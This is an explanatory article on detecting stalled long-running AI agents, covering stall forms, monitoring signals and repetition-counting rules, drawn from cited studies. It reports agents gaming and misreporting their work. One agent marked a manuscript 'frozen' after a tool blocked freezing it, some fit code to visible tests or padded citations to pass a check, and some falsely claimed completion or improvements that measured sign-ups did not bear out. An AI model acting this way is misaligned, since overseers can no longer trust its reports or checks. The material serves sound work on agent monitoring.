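# Detecting stalls in long-running AI agents

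## What a stalled agent is and why it can look busy

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools might run shell commands, search the web, edit files or look up a customer's order. Some agents run for hours with nobody watching and waste part of that time because they lose track of the task or wait for something that will never arrive. Meanwhile, their logs keep filling with reasonable-looking entries. Stall detection means trying to notice this from the record of the run while the agent is still running, which is difficult because useful work can leave much the same record.

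### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the text so far and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

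A step is one model turn, plus the tool call it makes and the result it receives. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The harness is the program around the model. It runs the tool calls, keeps the context (the text the model sees) and decides when the run ends.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists four ways its agent's loop can end: the model calls a completion tool, the model replies in plain text, three attempts to recover from an error fail in a row, or the step count reaches a safety limit. None of these conditions depends on whether the work is advancing. An agent that keeps making valid tool calls and never signals that it is done will run until it reaches the step limit, unless someone adds another check.

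A stall is a stretch of a run in which the agent makes no progress towards its goal, whether or not it is active. Agents can recover from stalls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a loop that runs without progress towards the goal "stagnation", which is nearly the same idea, but a stall as defined here also includes silent waiting. A hard phase, by contrast, is a stretch of useful work with few visible results, such as reading code or waiting for a long job.

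Checking for durable changes helps tell the two apart. A durable change is a change to the files, records or other state the agent works on, as opposed to new text in its transcript. The term comes from *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), in which the IdeaHorizon team describes a platform for scientific agents. The platform's harness takes a fingerprint of the project's workspace and checks whether successive turns have altered it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the same distinction with an agent that books flights. The agent may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

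Durable change is evidence of progress, but it doesn't prove it. An agent can spend hours making and undoing the same edit, and an agent that has read for thirty steps without changing anything can be nearly done.

### Forms of stall

The simplest form is a hung tool call, in which the agent issues a command that does not return. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) records a run in which the terminal session froze for 82 minutes. The agent stayed active during that time. It guessed that a script was slow, then that the terminal was waiting for input, and proposed various key sequences to free it, until the terminal recovered. A hang is also hard to recognise from the tool's result. *RECEIPT* (2026), which tested 158 invocations of commands that prompt the user for an answer, points out that a build and an unanswered question can both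 end in a timeout.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of an agent repeating the same call. The agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, with one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It ran the search three times without marking anything and got the same coordinates each time. The paper counts repeated calls as a loop only if they also return the same result. This distinction matters because an agent that checks on a build every minute repeats its call but may learn something new each time. In runs where the harness summarised older history, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed across six models, against 33.4% of runs without a loop. A loop is therefore a bad sign, although two in five looping runs still succeeded. The comparison also does not hold the task fixed, so hard tasks may cause both the loops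 and the failures.

In a cycle, the agent repeats two or three actions in turn. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of defects in coding-agent runs, describes the pattern A, B, A, B, in which the agent is stuck even though no call matches the one just before it. *CLI-Universe* (2026) reports a similar but more extreme case. An agent that had to download and compile an old version of the graphics program POV-Ray made the same web request 165 times, the same file search 151 times and the same text search 44 times within 357 turns.

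Some stalled agents try superficial variations on a failed strategy, changing the details of each call but keeping the same approach. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) shows a small model sending a series of near-identical web searches, although the earlier ones had failed to find the fact it needed. In *CLI-Universe*, another agent was setting up a compiler under a hard limit of 120 seconds per command. It decided that the environment was slow and raised its own time allowance from 1 second to 72,000, but the hard limit didn't change and the last attempt timed out like the first.

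Someone skimming the log is probably most likely to miss a stall when the agent keeps producing fluent output that changes nothing. Around turn 150 of the POV-Ray run, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was switching to archive.org, but its next command was the old web request. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) quotes an agent that wrote at turn 71 that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls, and then wrote the same thing again.

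In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) separate "progress stalls" from "silent semantic drift", in which an agent has stopped pursuing the user's goal but keeps taking plausible actions. Under the definition above, a drifting agent has also stalled, because its steps no longer bring the goal closer. It is a borderline case, since the agent may repeat nothing and still make durable changes.

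### What is not a stall

A crash stops the agent's process or a tool. A wrong answer is a fault in the result, and an agent that works steadily to the end can still give one. An agent gives up early when it decides to stop while useful steps remain. A stall can come before any of these, or before a success.

Records of how runs ended are therefore a poor guide to stalls. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison of harnesses, sorts failed runs into those that hit a 900-second time limit, exited with an error, used up their turns, declared success but failed the check, or stopped without claiming completion. None of these categories is specific to stalls. A run that looped for its last ten minutes before hitting the time limit falls in the same category as one that was working well and needed longer.

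Status fields have a similar weakness. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found in the source code of OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, that a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to finished. OpenHands therefore records a run as finished when the agent writes that it cannot get any further and calls no tool, even though the platform has a separate status for stuck agents.

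### Alive, active, making progress

An agent is alive if its process is running, and active if it is taking steps. It is making progress if its steps, or the job it is waiting for, bring it closer to its goal. An agent can be alive without being active, and active without making progress. An inactive agent can still be making progress if it is waiting for such a job.

A process usually shows that it is running by sending a heartbeat, a short signal at regular intervals. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for status reports, warns that an agent may send heartbeats from a separate thread, which keeps running while the main loop hangs. The protocol therefore adds a counter that the agent must increase whenever it completes a model call, a tool call or another step of work. If the counter goes too long without increasing during a task, the server marks the agent as stalled.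 Tasks that wait by design, such as those awaiting a person's approval, are exempt.

This catches a main loop that hangs, but not the agent that kept searching for the same server. Each useless search is a completed tool call, so it raises the protocol's "progressSeq" counter, which measures activity rather than progress.

| Situation | Alive | Active | Making progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process has crashed | no | no | no |
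| A command waits for an answer that nobody will give | yes | no | no |
| The agent repeats one search with one result | yes | yes | no |
| The agent waits for a long simulation that it needs | yes | no | yes |
| The agent traces a bug through unfamiliar files | yes | yes | yes |

A harness can observe the first two properties more or less directly. Progress it has to infer.

### Two agents at step 40

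Suppose two coding agents have each taken 40 steps on a bug in a large codebase, and their last 20 log entries look alike. Both have opened files, searched for function names and read the results, without repeating a call, hitting an error or editing a file. One is tracing the bug through five modules and will make a two-line fix at step 44. The other misread the bug report at step 12, has been exploring unrelated code ever since, and will still be reading at step 100.

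Heartbeats, step counters and searches for repeated calls cannot distinguish between these two agents, and a rule that requires a durable change by step 40 would stop both. But the tracing agent is not unusual. *PAUSE* (2026) reports that the first source-code edit comes a median of 60% of the way through a run, and *Termination Lag* (2026) puts it at a median step of 9 to 45, depending on the setting. *Termination Lag* also found that in runs that reached a correct patch, the first edit was already correct in 38–82% of cases, so the tracing agent may be one edit from finishing when its record looks worst.

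The two agents differ in whether their reading advances the task. The tracing agent's search at step 39 might use a name it found at step 36. He and colleagues call a step a "dead step" when its result has no effect on later messages, tool inputs, edits or decisions. The lost agent's log may contain more dead steps, but it may not, because an agent that carefully follows a wrong lead also builds each step on the one before.

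The record at step 40 may not yet contain the answer. When *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared attempts at the same task early in the run, its models predicted which would succeed about as well as a coin toss.

### Two errors and how to measure them

A monitor is a program that reads the record during a run and raises an alarm at signs of trouble. It can mistakenly stop a run that is making progress, or let a stalled one continue, which wastes money.

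Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give real examples of both errors in *StopLoss*. They trained small language models to read the last three steps of a coding agent's run and score the risk of failure. A score of 0.876 or more would stop the run. They replayed completed runs, so they knew how each one would have ended. In a run on the software library scikit-learn, the agent was repeatedly trying to recover its terminal at step 20. The risk score was 0.955, high enough to stop the run, but the completed run passed its tests. In a run on another library, SymPy, the score never rose above 0.550, and the log showed passing local tests and an agent ready to finish, but the run failed.

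The SymPy run looks more like a wrong answer than a stall. Liang and colleagues trained their monitor on whether runs eventually failed, not on whether they had stopped making progress. A monitor built only to detect stalls would have had little to react to in this run.

Stopping a run that would have succeeded loses the result and everything already spent on it. Failing to stop a stalled run wastes the cost of its remaining steps. Early stopping therefore lowers the cost per solved task only if the execution it avoids is worth more than the monitoring and the lost successes combined. On one set of harder tasks, the monitor stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded, and the cost per solved task still fell by 24.2%. Someone who pays for computing time might accept that trade, but someone who needed the bugs in those runs fixed would not.

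We need a few more terms to measure these errors. The baseline is the description of healthy behaviour that a monitor compares a run against. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) builds the baseline from healthy runs alone, so the monitor needs no examples of failure. The onset is the step at which a run turns from healthy to stalled or failing. For the lost agent above, the onset is step 12, though nobody knows that at the time.

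At each step $t$, the monitor computes a suspicion score $s_t$, and it raises an alarm the first time $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The detection delay is the number of steps between the onset of the stall and the alarm. If the lost agent, which stalled at step 12, triggers the alarm at step 60, the delay is 48 steps. An alarm during healthy work is a false alarm, and the false-alarm budget is the share of healthy runs that a monitor may flag. Dubey uses this budget to set the threshold. Because a single crossing raises the alarm, what matters is the highest score in each run. With a budget of 5% and 200 healthy runs set aside for setting the threshold, ten runs should have a highest score above $\theta$. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms, but also longer delays and more missed stalls.

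AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) evaluates a monitor without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random failing run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. If two failing runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two successful runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the failing run scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not measure delay, so a monitor whose scores separate the runs only at the last step can reach 1.0 even though that is too late to save anything. It also compares failed runs with successful ones, so a run that stalled for an hour and then recovered counts as a success.

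## Choosing which signals to record

A harness can log each tool call's duration, cost and any error, along with what the agent wrote and which files changed. A monitor needs signals that differ between an agent that is stalled and one that is working on a hard part of the task. Most of the logged signals differ less than one would expect, and some of the better ones are available only for certain models or tasks.

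### Elapsed time

The simplest monitor is a timeout, which raises an alarm when a tool call runs longer than a fixed limit. It catches hung calls, but even when nothing is wrong, a few calls take far longer than most. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports a median tool-call latency of 1.19 seconds and a 95th percentile of 70 seconds on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that agents answer by searching the web and reading pages. One call in twenty therefore takes more than 58 times as long as the median call.

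If 5% of calls exceed a 70-second limit and latencies are independent, the chance that no call in a 40-call run exceeds it is $0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$, so the timeout would raise an alarm in about 87% of runs. To keep false alarms to 5% of runs, the limit would have to be so high that only about one call in 780 exceeds it, and a call that really hangs would then hold up the run for much longer. These figures are rough because slow calls probably cluster in the same runs, which would lower the 87%, and a few of them may have been real hangs.

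Coding agents have the same problem. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, with about 430,000 tool calls. Only 4% of calls lasted longer than a minute, but they took up 85% of total tool time. Setting a separate limit for each tool helps only partly, because the median call to Claude Code's shell tool takes less than a second, but some calls can run for minutes. *ThunderAgent* (2026) found that latency was stable for light local tools but heavy-tailed for remote services. A tight timeout is therefore reasonable for reading a local file, but not for a web search or a build.

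The monitor should also count time only while the agent has a request to work on. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, 92.3% of session time passed while the agent waited for the user's next message. Codex has a separate tool that waits for an earlier command to finish, and that tool accounted for about three quarters of Codex's measured tool time. A hung command can therefore appear in the log as a series of short waits, unless the harness also records when the command started.

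No timeout will catch an agent that repeats a useless search, as long as each search returns within a second.

### Tokens and cost

Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and providers bill by them. An agent's token total grows with every step, whether or not the step is useful, so a cap on tokens limits the cost of a stall but does not detect one. Detecting a stall from spending requires knowing what a healthy run of the same task costs.

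That is hard to know in advance. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models four times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On average, a model's most expensive attempt at a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases attempts at one problem differed by a factor of 30. Experts' estimates of difficulty helped little. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that fuller task descriptions lowered average spending but not its variance.

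Models also differ too much in how many steps they take to share a threshold. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents manage changing workloads, the median trial took 320 steps with GLM-5.3, 72 with Claude Opus 5 and 40 with GPT-5.6-sol.

Spending is still somewhat informative. When Bai, Huang and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive attempts viewed and edited the same files more often, but a monitor that can detect repeated views directly has little need to infer them from cost. Even in a healthy run, the 200th step usually costs more than the tenth, because the model re-reads its earlier context at every step. This re-reading made up 59.5% of the cost in the logs of Zhu and colleagues.

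### Error flags

An agent's error rate is a weak signal of a stall. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, a business platform, and found similar error rates in both. Agents often recover from an error by correcting the command. A raw error count is even less useful, because it grows with the number of steps. The median trial in *AOS-Bench* had 8 failed tool results with GLM-5.3 and 2 with Claude Opus 5, but in both cases that was about 2–3% of steps.

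The agent's behaviour after an error is more informative. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools and sorted the failed runs by behaviour. In 48.6% of them, the agent kept calling tools intensively after the first error without recovering, which fits the definition of a stall fairly well. In another 26.7%, it gave up early. A harness should therefore record whether the same error returns and whether a later call gets past it.

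A single bad tool call, even a serious one, is weak evidence that a run will fail. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 coding runs for hallucinated tool calls, which rest on false assumptions about the environment, and found at least one in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. An alarm triggered by the first such call would therefore flag nearly a third of successful runs.

Conversely, an agent can spend a long time on calls that achieve nothing but return no errors. One ServiceNow task required an administrator to act as another user. The agent found what looked like the right web address and the server returned status 200 (success), but the switch never took effect because it depended on browser cookies. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes similar cases among scientific tools, where a query appears to succeed but returns too little information to support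 the conclusion the agent needs to draw.

### Actions and text

Tool names alone reveal little, since three tools account for more than 80% of the calls in the logs of Zhu and colleagues. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) points out that one shell call may search a file while another runs the tests. The harness therefore has to record each call's arguments too, and it also needs the result to find loops as Chen and colleagues define them.

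Exact matching works less well for agents that operate a screen, because two clicks on the same button rarely land on the same point. *CANDID* (2026) instead compares the type of action and the distance between targets. It flags a possible loop when a proposed click would be the third of its kind near one spot within a short window. Scrolling and waiting have no target, so it compares only the type of action. Because this also flags agents that are scrolling through a long page for a good reason, *CANDID* has a model confirm the loop before it intervenes.

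Text similarity can catch an agent that keeps restating the same plan. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* flags consecutive reasoning steps with a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Computed on words, this is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "I will run the test again" and "I will run the build again" share five of seven distinct words, or 71%, just under the threshold. A one-word change can hide a repeated plan, but it can also mark a new step, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

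*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) compares the meaning of steps rather than their exact wording. Its rule checks whether a block of steps repeats the one before it with no observable progress, and a language model can make that judgment. This catches repetition even when the wording changes, but the monitor then depends on how the language model classifies progress.

Text can also change while the agent's behaviour stays the same, as in the POV-Ray run, and the agent's reasoning may be unreadable. Claude Code and Codex log reasoning only in encrypted form, so a monitor that reads text has to rely on the messages the agent writes for the user.

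### Signals from inside the model

While a model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from past runs to predict whether a new run will succeed. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, built probes for three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses a probe to stop runs without calling a second model.

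The probes in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) required the model's weights and the exact tokens of each run. Customers of a closed model cannot use such probes because they do not have access to the weights.

Detectors that use only the log may not lose much accuracy. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, compared log features with an internal signal on 2,183 runs of web agents. They computed 31 simple features from the log, such as counts of repeated actions, loops and errors. The internal signal was the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens, which are easier to obtain than activations. Both methods had to distinguish partial runs that were still on track from those that had already made a critical, uncorrected error. The study covered five models on two benchmarks,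 which gave ten settings, and token probabilities were available for four of the models. In those eight settings, each method had the higher AUROC four times. The log features' AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.85 across all ten settings.

Their target is closer to a stall than the final outcome is, because the part of a failed run before things go wrong counts as healthy. However, a language model located the critical errors, and in a check on 150 runs it came within one step of the human label in only 80% of cases.

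### Test results and the state of the work

A test suite measures something the user cares about, but its results may stay the same for a long time while the agent makes progress. For example, a repair that needs three edits may pass no new test until the third.

Test results can also improve while the real work does not. SpecBench, a benchmark that Park and Choi (2026) discuss in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measures the gap between a coding agent's results on tests it can see and on tests it can't. The gap grows steeply with task length. The IdeaHorizon team saw a similar effect in their platform for scientific agents, where one quality check stopped any run with fewer than five citations. An agent could pass by scattering five references through the text, while a short paper with three solid ones failed.

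Reading the files or records directly avoids some of these problems. In the ServiceNow example, checking which user was logged in would have exposed the failed switch. But these files and records are only reliable signals if the agent can't write to them. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a run in which a tool blocked the agent from freezing a manuscript, so the agent saved the file again with a field marking it as frozen. The platform now follows the rule that "reports are not facts" and computes whatever it can from its own records.

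Even in an accurate record, many changes may not be progress. In Bai, Huang and colleagues' study, around half of the less efficient models' file views and edits involved files they had already viewed or edited.

*AgentLoop* (2026) suggests also recording, as separate signals, whether the context has stopped changing and whether the task still has an unmet requirement. Once the context stops changing, the agent should finish if every requirement is met, but it may be stuck if one is not. A harness can record the second signal only if somebody has listed the requirements.

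### Asking the agent

One possible signal is the agent's own report of its progress, since the agent has received its task and everything in the run as input. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers. The agent had to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. To find the correct tag, the experimenters replayed the conversation in a fresh environment and read its state. The state doesn't distinguish the first two stages, so they accepted either of those tags before the agent's first action.

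Of eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks, four usually left out the stage tag. Among those that included it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct at 91–99% of checkpoints before acting and 87–89% after completion, but only 6–12% in between. For the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82–90% of the wrong tags at that point named a stage the agent had already left, so most of these errors understated progress. Some newer models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5) were correct at 74–100% of checkpoints in the middle but only 48–64% after completion, when they still reported unfinished work. The GPT-6 Astra figures include tags that the benchmark's strict format check had rejected.

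A second test used 12 scripted scenarios, which let the experimenters choose when a report was due. The most common faults were missing reports and tool calls in place of reports. Telling the model the correct stage did not generally close the gap, so ignorance of the stage can't be the whole explanation. More relevant to stalls, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the experimenters withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, although the task was no closer to done. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which caused the increase.

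Even perfectly accurate stage tags would not reveal a stall, because an agent that gets stuck after changing something should report the same stage as one that is working well.

Models' own estimates of success were a weak signal in two studies. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks and asked the same models for the probability of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. The average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five percentage points of each other. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.64. For the web agents of Pan and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54–0.69 and did worse than the simple features from the log in all ten settings.

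### When the agent's judgement controls the loop

Some harnesses go further and use a model's judgement to decide which work to keep. Park and Choi tested the consequences in a small controlled experiment. Their agent edited a service's sign-up web application to increase the number of sign-ups. A simulator computed this number from four properties of the live pages: whether they had a clear call-to-action button, how large they were, how many steps the sign-up took and how long the text was.

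The agent and the simulator ran in separate containers on networks with no route between them, so the agent could not reach the simulator or its records. Before each run, the experimenters confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret string from the simulator's side.

In each cycle the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and the harness rolled back the others. The agent, its tools and the task stayed the same while the experimenters compared three evaluators:

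- The first relied on the agent's own claim that the change was an improvement.
- The second was a stronger model, which read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence and to reject by default.
- The third accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose.

Each evaluator controlled three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

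| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes with no gain or a loss | Average sign-ups at the peak | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Model reading the transcript and files | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 8 | 0%, by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All the runs started from an average of 33.3 sign-ups and improved with the first change, since the original pages had obvious faults. In one self-judged run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise, an email field and a named testimonial, describing each as an improvement, but sign-ups fell to 91. A check for durable changes would not have helped, because the first evaluator also required the agent to edit files, and all 18 cycles passed.

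The stronger model was more critical, but it still accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the helpful ones. For example, it approved a restyled section with a list of benefits, which made the page heavier and reduced sign-ups by 23. Its reasons were plausible, but the transcript and files could not show how visitors would respond.

Park and Choi then ran a control task in which the evaluator could tell from the files whether the agent had succeeded. The task called for a page with a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes here, accepting each change that met a further requirement and rejecting those that added nothing, so it matched the evaluator with direct measurements. The agent's own claims remained useless, since half the changes accepted on that basis brought no gain. The judge's mistakes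 on the first task evidently came from a lack of information, not ability.

This is a pilot with one open-ended task, one agent model and three repetitions, so the judge's 44% is only four changes out of nine. The rates also depend on the simulator's weights for its four properties. The contrast between the two tasks is more convincing than any single percentage.

Park and Choi began with a real case in which an agent ran a consumer web service for six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. Once acceptance depended on outside measurements, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. The case had no comparison group, and Park and Choi offer it only as motivation for their experiment.

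### A rule for choosing

The best signal is one that cannot move unless the work moves. An agent can't raise the simulated sign-ups by describing its changes well. Similarly, if an agent has to move customer records to a new database, an independent query can count the records that have arrived intact. Signals that fail this test can look healthy during a stall, and most of them can also look bad during useful work:

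| Signal | Looks healthy during a stall | Looks bad during useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Tool latency | A useless search returns at once | A build takes ten minutes |
| Tokens and cost | The agent repeats cheap calls | A long task needs a long context |
| Error flags | A server reports success but changes nothing | The agent corrects a command by trial and error |
| Actions and arguments | The agent varies a failed approach | The agent checks on a running job |
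| Text similarity | The agent rewords the same plan | The agent writes similar notes on different files |
| Visible tests | The agent fits its code to the tests | No test passes until the last edit |
| Changes in the workspace | The agent makes and undoes an edit | The agent reads before its first edit |
| The agent's own report | The agent claims an improvement | The agent names a stage it has already left |

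The rule protects against false signs of progress, but an agent that produces no signal has not necessarily stalled, and the signal may still measure the wrong thing. In one of Park and Choi's runs, the agent removed the step that verifies email addresses. Sign-ups rose, but a real business might only have gained more fake accounts.

If a task has no such signal, it is sometimes possible to create one. Park and Choi's control task shows how much a list of checkable requirements can help, provided that the list captures what the user wants. This works for a database migration or a form with known fields. It works less well for a literature review or an essay, where an agent can fill every heading without saying anything useful. Diagnosing a bug has no natural count of progress either, since an agent may read for an hour before it finds the cause. Restructuring code is meant to leave the program's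 behaviour unchanged, so the test score can stay flat whether the agent is doing good work or none. If the goal is to win customers, sales are a good signal in principle, but they are noisy and may respond weeks after the run has ended. For tasks like these, a monitor has to rely on the weaker signals, starting with repetition.

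## Rules that catch repeated calls and unchanged work

A repetition rule keeps a list of the agent's recent actions and raises an alarm when the same action appears too often. It needs no training data or second model, and anyone can check afterwards why it raised an alarm. The hard part is deciding when two actions count as the same and how many repeats should trigger the alarm.

### Matching a call and its result

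The harness applies the rule after each tool call:

1. It normalises the call. Two requests for the first 50 lines of a file may differ in spacing or in the order of their arguments, so the harness rewrites both in one standard form.
2. It hashes the tool's name and arguments. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string, and the same text always gives the same string, so the harness can compare calls without storing them in full.
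3. It adds the observation, which is the result the tool returned.
4. It counts how many of the last $W$ entries match the newest one, including the newest itself, and raises an alarm if the count reaches $k$.

Chen and colleagues count step $t$ as a looping action if its entry $x_t$ equals $x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. The entry is $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$, where $a_t$ is the call at step $t$, $\kappa(a_t)$ is its normalised form and $o_t$ is the observation. One earlier match anywhere in the run is enough, so $W$ is the whole run and $k = 2$.

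Some published rules leave out the observation. Take again the agent that checks on a build every minute. Every call is the same, so a rule with $k = 3$ that compares only calls raises an alarm at the third request, whatever the build is doing. With the observation included, the outcome depends on what the status command prints:

| The status command prints | The build is | Rule on the call alone | Rule on the call and result |
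|---|---|---|---|
| A rising count of compiled files | advancing | alarm | no alarm |
| The same count each time | stuck | alarm | alarm |
| Only the word "running" | advancing | alarm | alarm |
| "Running" and the current time | stuck | alarm | no alarm |

The observation doesn't fix the errors in the last two rows. A harness can fix the last one by removing times and similar counters from the result before comparing it. The third row needs a better status command, because nothing in the record distinguishes this build from a stuck one.

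An exact match can also be informative if the agent changed something between the calls. Suppose it edits a file, reruns the tests and gets the same failure. Under Chen and colleagues' definition this is a loop, but the agent has learned that the edit did not fix the bug.

One remedy is to compare both the action and the state in which the agent takes it. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, tested this in text-based games and simulated household tasks with Jev, a fast model that picks an action from a list without writing out its reasoning. Depending on the environment, their description of the state includes the agent's location, what it carries and which actions are available. It leaves out the step number and the history, since those change even when the agent is repeating itself.

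### How many repeats are too many

Published systems use different values for both $W$ and $k$. The table compares OpenHands, the terminal agent OpenDev from *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, and the harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for their experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. It also includes ToolPulse, a monitor that Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, placed between a coding agent and its tools.

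| System | What must match | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Call and result | 4 in a row | Flags the agent as stuck |
| OpenDev | Call | 3 among the last 20 | Warns, then pauses for the user |
| Fan and colleagues | Call | 5 in a row | Sends a reminder |
| Fan and colleagues | Failing call | 8 in a row | Ends the run |
| ToolPulse | Call | 3 in a row | Sends a reminder |

A rule that requires identical actions in a row misses cycles. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, Jev had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. It examined the microwave, opened it, closed it, examined it again and then proposed to examine it once more. No three consecutive actions were the same, so a rule that requires three in a row would not have fired. Yu and colleagues' rule did fire, because it counts matching actions in the same state even when other actions come between them.

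A wider window can flag an agent that is making progress. An agent that fixes a bug by editing the code and rerunning one test command can reach its third identical test call within six steps. OpenDev's rule then issues a warning and skips the call, even if more tests pass each time. Fan and colleagues' harness avoids this because the edits interrupt the sequence of identical calls. It also doesn't end the run when an agent keeps repeating a successful call. The agent gets a reminder but can continue, which allows it to wait for a slow build.

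There is little evidence for any particular threshold. Fan and colleagues kept their rule fixed, so their experiments don't measure its effect. Yang and colleagues chose three after a pilot on 30 Python bugs. When one of their models ran without reminders, it immediately repeated a call in three cases, and moved on at the next step each time. They concluded that a monitor should give the agent a chance to correct itself, which is sensible but based on few cases.

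Yu and colleagues compared thresholds on 60 game tasks, with one run each. When an action had already occurred a set number of times in the same state, the harness handed control to a stronger model for two steps. The agent solved 53 tasks with a threshold of either one or two earlier occurrences, and 47 with a threshold of three. The threshold of three also required more calls to the stronger model than the threshold of two (975 against 833).

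Summarising the context can also make an agent loop more. The 8-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues tested looped in 29.0% of runs with the full history available, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised older history. They also deleted the record of the latest completed call at 300 points in these runs. The model then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. A repetition rule should therefore keep its list of past calls outside the agent's context, where summarising cannot erase it, and its designer should expect more alarms in harnesses that summarise often.

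### Two counters with different powers

In *Research-Native by Construction*, the platform's harness keeps two counters. The repeat counter goes up when the agent's whole response (its text, tool names and arguments) is identical to the previous one and the turn has produced no durable change. The harness issues a warning when this counter reaches three and ends the run when it reaches six. The stall counter goes up with every consecutive turn that produces no durable change, whatever the agent writes. It triggers a notice every 15 turns but never ends the run.

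The counters have different powers because healthy work would trip them at different rates. A healthy agent may go many turns without a durable change during a hard phase of reading or waiting, so a rule that ended runs after such a stretch would stop agents doing the most demanding work. Identical responses that change nothing have fewer innocent explanations, so the harness can act on them with less risk.

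If neither of the two agents at step 40 had changed anything since the start, both would have received notices at steps 15 and 30 and carried on. The tracing agent would have reached its fix, and the lost agent would have done more useless reading. *Research-Native by Construction* mentions a case in which the agent that coordinates the others spent 47 turns waiting on whether one of them should continue. The stall counter produces three notices over 47 turns without a durable change and does nothing else.

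The repeat counter also misses an agent that makes the same call but rewords its message each time, because no two of its responses are identical. An agent waiting for a job on another machine may check on it by making the same call, with no message, six times. The job changes nothing in the workspace and the counter does not compare the tool's results, so it can end a run that is only waiting. The platform keeps a register of long jobs, with an expected duration and a way to check progress for each. A harness could use such a register to recognise legitimate waits. *Research-Native by Construction* describes the design but does not test the thresholds.

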